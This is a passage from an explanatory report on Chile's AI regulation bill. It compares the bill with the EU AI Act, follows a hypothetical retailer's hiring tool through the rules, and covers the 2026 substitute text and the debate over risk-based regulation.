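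The government's bill also has no separate chapter on general-purpose models, the large systems on which other companies build their products. Suppliers of pre-trained models appear in the text mainly as parties that help operators deal with faulty systems. The EU Act requires labels on deepfakes, as did the deputies' motion, but the government's bill does not.

The Chilean bill would restrict police use of live facial recognition in public places less than either of its models, the EU Act and the deputies' motion. The EU Act bans police use except for purposes such as finding missing people or suspects in serious crimes, and normally requires prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The deputies' motion would have required a court order. The bill would ban the technology for everyone except police and prosecutors, who could use it against any crime without a court order.

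Two provisions go beyond the EU Act. People harmed by an AI system could sue its operator for compensation in a fast-track procedure and ask the court to stop the harmful conduct. The bill would also amend Chilean copyright law so that developers could analyse large numbers of published works without payment or permission, provided this was not a disguised way of exploiting the works. EU copyright law has a similar exception but generally lets rights holders opt out of commercial use, which the Chilean article does not.

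The European model has been changing. The EU Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans have applied since February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most duties for high-risk AI were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

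### A company that screens job applicants

Suppose a retailer in Santiago buys a recruitment tool from an American company. The tool ranks CVs, gives applicants a personality score and reads their facial expressions in video interviews. Under the 2024 text, the retailer is an "implementer" and the American company is a "provider". The bill covers both because the retailer uses the results in Chile.

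The retailer would probably have to switch off the expression reader at once, since the bill bans inferring emotions in workplaces. The European Commission's guidance applies the equivalent EU ban to recruitment, and a Chilean regulator could easily do the same, although a lawyer might object that an applicant at home is not in a workplace. Keeping the feature would risk the top fine of 20,000 UTM.

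It is harder to tell whether the bill would ban the personality score. Its definition of social scoring includes classifying people by personality traits in a way that leads to "harmful or unjustifiably discriminatory" treatment. Losing a job opportunity is arguably harmful, so a strict reading could make the score illegal. The EU's version requires the treatment to be disproportionate or to occur in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. The Chilean bill lacks those limits, so its ban could cover ordinary personality tests, which the ministry presumably did not intend.

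The retailer's CV ranking would most likely count as high-risk under the government's bill, because it can discriminate against people looking for work. But the bill does not mention hiring, so the retailer would have to wait for the ministry's list to be sure. The deputies' motion and the EU Act both list hiring as high-risk.

If hiring is on the list, the American company would need suitable training data, documentation and automatic records. The retailer would need trained staff to supervise the rankings and a system to monitor them. If biased training data then led the tool to reject qualified women, in breach of the rules, the companies would have to disable, withdraw or recall it. A rejected applicant could sue for compensation or complain to the agency, which would have six months to finish any proceedings against the companies. The fine for breaking the high-risk rules could reach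 10,000 UTM. The substitute text that the government filed in December 2026 would instead leave penalties to other laws, according to *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026).

It is also unclear when the retailer's duties would begin. The law would take effect on the first working day of the year after its publication, but the ministry would have twelve months from publication to issue the list of high-risk systems. A law published in November would apply from January, perhaps ten months before companies knew which systems were on it. A transitional clause apparently meant to close this gap refers to a regulation under article 25, but that article sets the fines, and the regulation is in article 30.

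## The bill in parliament and the government's 2026 replacement text

The Chamber of Deputies worked on the AI bill for seventeen months, cut it by almost half and sent it to the Senate in October 2025. Chile then changed government, and on 4 December 2026 President José Antonio Kast's administration filed a substitute text to replace the bill's risk-based approach. A separate bill on deepfakes, which the deputies approved in general in July 2026 with 128 votes, is easy to confuse with this one. Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026) describes that bill as regulating AI too.

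### The Supreme Court's opinion

Chile's constitution requires parliament to consult the Supreme Court on bills that affect the courts' powers. The Chamber asked only about article 27, which covers challenges to the data protection agency's decisions, and the judges added remarks on articles 28 and 29, which cover compensation. Their opinion of 21 June 2024, Poder Judicial's *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"* (2024), therefore takes no position on whether Chile should follow Europe in regulating AI.

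Under article 27, a company that disagreed with a fine would have fifteen working days to complain to the court of appeal where it was based. The court could suspend the fine to prevent irreparable harm, and could later uphold, change or cancel it. The judges mostly approved of this procedure because it resembled a model they had proposed in 2021 for disputes with public bodies. Chile has about a hundred such procedures, each with its own rules. The judges suggested letting complainants correct a defective filing, and asked parliament to specify what kind of appeal the Supreme Court would hear. They also supported the fast-track procedure for people harmed by AI.

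### Seventeen months in the Chamber

*Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025), a critique from the Universidad Católica's public policy centre, summarises the many objections heard by the Chamber's science committee. Amazon considered the definitions of unacceptable and high risk too broad. The Transparency Council, which oversees access to public information, feared conflicts with existing law and needless restrictions on systems already in use. ALAI, an association of internet companies, expected more paperwork and legal uncertainty. Another witness noted that the data protection agency would gain wide powers without a clear increase in its budget.

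The government amended its own bill five times. The August 2025 amendments aligned it with the National Data Centres Plan and recognised the state's role in enabling AI infrastructure, according to *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate*, an article from CADE, a project on civil society and digital policy.

Sources give two dates for the Chamber's approval. The Sociable, a technology news site, reports that the Chamber voted on 4 August 2025 and the bill then went to committee. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that the Chamber approved the text and sent it to the Senate on 13 October. The first was probably the vote on the bill in general and the second the vote on its articles, since the law firm ECIJA's *AI bill moves forward in Chile* (2025) still placed the bill in the Chamber on 30 September.

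The deputies changed the bill considerably:

- They reduced it from 31 permanent articles to 18.
- They removed the advisory council that would have proposed the list of high-risk systems.
- They required labels on synthetic audio, images, video and text, which the government's original had left out.
- They widened the Transparency Council's mandate.

The definition of high risk also became narrower. The version that reached the Senate mentions only fundamental rights and no longer lists health, safety, the environment or consumers. The constitution protects health and a clean environment, so the new wording may exclude less than it seems to, but consumers' financial losses are harder to bring under fundamental rights.

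It is less clear who would enforce the shortened bill. CADE reports that a "dedicated enforcement authority" did not advance, although the government originally gave the job to the data protection agency. A Senate summary from November 2026 still describes an institution that would supervise companies, impose fines and audit high-risk systems.

### What the Senate committee controls

In the Senate, the bill went to the Future Challenges committee, which organizes Congreso Futuro. For the first time, the committee could change the wording of a general AI law instead of recommending one. It can call witnesses, set deadlines and vote on each amendment, though the full Senate can overrule it.

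The committee's membership has also changed almost completely. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026) lists Rojo Edwards as chair and Daniella Cicardini, Ricardo Celis, Luciano Cruz-Coke and Manuel José Ossandón as the other members. Only Cruz-Coke was a member in 2024, and none of the five senators who initiated the 2019 report on AI remains. The current members inherited the committee's link with Congreso Futuro but may not share their predecessors' views on AI.

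Those earlier views were less favourable to the bill than the government's account of its sources suggests. In 2023, according to Amunátegui and colleagues, the committee held that Chile was not ready for a framework law on AI and should first find out where existing laws fell short. Its working group agreed on the need to legislate on basic principles, but it also discussed regulating the harm AI causes instead of sorting systems by risk. Although Boric's ministers cited this group as a source of their bill, Kast's ministers could just as easily use its views to argue against the bill.

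Neither side seems to have relied on Congreso Futuro. CNN Chile, CADE, and Amunátegui and colleagues all describe the bill's origins, but none of them links the bill or the objections to it with a talk at the event.

### Kast's government changes course

Kast took office in March 2026 and appointed Ximena Lincolao science minister. By late August she was calling the inherited bill "incongruent" and criticising its European emphasis on risk prevention and bans, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). She looked instead to the United States and Singapore, which she associated with investment and innovation.

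Singapore has no general AI law. It relies on rules for finance and personal data, a framework for testing AI systems and, since 2024, guidance on generative AI. The United States has no general federal AI law either, though California passed a law for large AI developers in 2025.

In October Lincolao called the choice between innovation and safety a "false" dilemma and argued that a country that only observes is a passenger. She wanted a more flexible text without risk categories that would allow development, testing and experimentation "at all levels", according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026).

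At the end of August the government promised its text within days, but the text took more than three months. Part of the delay may have come from inside the government. The ministry that manages the President's legislation, Kast's advisers and the finance ministry all raised technical, legal or fiscal objections to Lincolao's draft, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026).

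The main fiscal objection was to 100% accelerated depreciation for technology firms, which would let a firm deduct the whole cost of equipment from its taxable profit in the first year. At a tax rate of 25%, for example, a firm that bought servers for 100 million pesos would save 25 million in tax that year, instead of 5 million a year for five years. The total deduction is the same, but the treasury collects some of the tax later. Finance minister Jorge Quiroz's team rejected the proposal, according to T13's *Diferencias de Lincolao con Hacienda por la ley de IA* (2026).

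Meanwhile the senators had been waiting for the government's text. In early November they went ahead without it and unanimously approved the inherited bill in general, which made it ready for a vote of the full Senate. They provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments. The vote accepted only the idea of legislating, so a senator who wanted European rules and one who wanted to remove them could both support it.

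### The substitute text

The government filed its text on the day of the deadline. Lincolao told Diario Financiero that it "enshrines the freedom to innovate". Olmos and Rivera describe it as an enabling framework law, meaning one that mainly permits and encourages the development and use of AI. The table compares the government's text with the version the Senate received from the Chamber.

| Issue | Version from the Chamber | Substitute text |
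|---|---|---|
| Basic approach | Four levels of risk, with bans at the top | Enabling framework law, planned without risk categories |
| Permission before launch | Not required | Not required |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 20,000 UTM | Left to sectoral and general laws |
| The state | Also promotes AI and its infrastructure | A strong focus of the text |
| Copyright | Infringement by an AI system counts as an "incident" | Use of protected works left for debate |

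The original 2024 bill also required no prior authorisation. Semanario Local reported that when Etcheverry presented it, she explained that companies would classify their own systems from an official list, without certification before launch. The ministry was still defending the bill on this ground in 2025.

The bigger change is to the penalties. The inherited bill creates offences specific to AI, whereas under the substitute text a company would be punished only if it broke some other law. The government left tax incentives to be settled in the parliamentary debate. Only the President can propose tax changes, so senators cannot add the depreciation rule on their own, and Lincolao would still have to persuade the finance ministry.

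The new text may be closer to Japan's 2025 AI law than to anything in the United States. According to Amunátegui and colleagues, the Japanese law has no risk classes. It sets basic principles, divides responsibility for governance and leaves most concrete requirements to later laws and policies.

### What would change for the retailer

A Santiago retailer that uses an American company's AI tool to rank job applicants' CVs would probably have to meet the duties for high-risk systems under the bill the government inherited. CNN Chile's summary of the bill lists employment among the uses with stricter limits. According to the summary, the bill also applies only to operators based in Chile, which could exclude the tool's American supplier, though the summary may be loosely worded on this point.

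The bill's treatment of the tool that reads applicants' facial expressions is less clear than it was in 2024. Amunátegui and colleagues note that the bill defines emotion-recognition systems but never mentions them again. The Chamber may therefore have removed the original ban on inferring emotions at work, or it may have kept the ban in different words.

Under the substitute text, the retailer would not face a fine under the AI law for either feature. It would still have to obey the laws against discrimination and the 2024 data protection law, which was due to take effect in December 2026. That law lets people object to significant decisions based on automated processing of their data. A retailer that misused applicants' data could face a basic fine of up to 20,000 UTM under it, the same amount as in the inherited bill.

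The difference would be greatest where the retailer handled the data lawfully but the ranking was poor. If the substitute text has no equivalent to the 2024 bill's duties on records and human supervision, a woman who suspected the tool had ranked her lower because of her sex would have much less evidence to take to court.

### The case against the European model

Amunátegui and colleagues, two legal scholars and a mathematician, published the most detailed criticism of the bill in December 2025, before Kast took office. They compare a framework law on AI to a "framework law on electricity". A customer service chatbot raises questions of consumer law, while one used in surgery raises questions of medical liability, so they would leave each to the regulator that knows the field. They argue that a general law on top would add costs and leave companies unsure which authority to follow. They see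 general-purpose models as a further problem, because a model with many possible uses does not fit into one risk level.

The bill partly avoids this last problem by classifying uses instead of models, so the same model could be low-risk in a shop and high-risk in a hospital. But a supplier may not know how its customers will use a model, so it may not know which duties to prepare for.

A more practical objection is the cost of compliance. Chile's AI industry is small, and the EU already had strong data protection and cybersecurity rules when it regulated AI. Respondents to a 2024 expert consultation, cited by Amunátegui and colleagues, predicted that companies would hide their use of AI because they could not afford to comply. If that happened, the regulator would know least about the companies with the fewest safeguards.

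Boric's ministry replied that companies needed no permission and would have to meet the requirements only for particular uses. The original bill also offered small firms lighter rules and priority access to test environments. These points respond well to the complaint that companies would face a bureaucracy before they could sell anything, a complaint that fits the EU better than Chile. They respond less well to the concern about legal uncertainty, because a small firm that put its own product in the wrong category could still be fined.

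Amunátegui and colleagues also treat Europe's delays as evidence of bad design. The delays show that the rules were harder to apply than the EU expected, which is a fair warning for a country with fewer specialists. But they are little evidence of whether the rules protect people once they take effect.

### The case for keeping specific rules

Aldo Valle, who succeeded Etcheverry as Boric's science minister, defended the bill as offering "protected rights, enabled innovation, and public trust". In a presentation to CCS, the Santiago chamber of commerce, the ministry argued that AI was spreading in critical sectors and that innovation needed rules people could trust. It also warned that Chile was becoming dependent on the few companies and countries that control chips, cloud services and the largest models.

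When Kast's government announced its change of course, experts warned that it would be difficult to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected (Corvalán, 2026, *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*). Álvarez and Mena had recorded a similar worry in 2024, that flexible principles might have no practical effect. In a newspaper column, *Ley de IA en Chile*, Gandolfi (2026) asks which model would both protect people and help Chile develop its own AI. Lincolao and Valle each claim to offer such a model, so they disagree mainly about whether existing laws are enough.

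Amunátegui and colleagues would drop the risk levels and the fines attached to them, but they also want the law to set general standards for building AI, including traceability and testing in proportion to foreseeable harm. If someone sued a company certified under a recognised international standard, the court would presume that the company had been careful. Public bodies would have to register their systems and have them audited before using them to allocate benefits. A replacement text that only removed the risk levels would adopt only part of this proposal.

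Their reliance on the courts also has a weakness, which they partly acknowledge. Digital harms are often small, spread over many people and hard to price, so hardly anyone has a reason to sue. A job applicant, for example, may lose only one chance at one job, and most applicants will never learn that software ranked them. A regulator that can investigate without waiting for a lawsuit is better suited to such cases. The data protection agency could handle some of them, but only where personal data is the problem and only if it has enough staff.

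### The return to the Chamber

The substitute text probably stays close enough to the bill's central ideas to be admissible, since the first article of the inherited version already aims to promote AI as well as regulate its uses. If the senators adopt it, the bill will return to the Chamber, where the deputies will decide whether to give up the rules they approved in 2025.

The government cannot count on legislators' agreement. On 20 May 2026, it lost a vote on a copyright exception for data analysis by 104 to 43, with seven abstentions, according to EU SEE, a project that monitors conditions for civil society. The exception was similar to the one in the original AI bill. The substitute text leaves out copyright, which avoids an immediate repeat of that defeat, but AI developers would still lack the exception that the science and finance ministries had supported.
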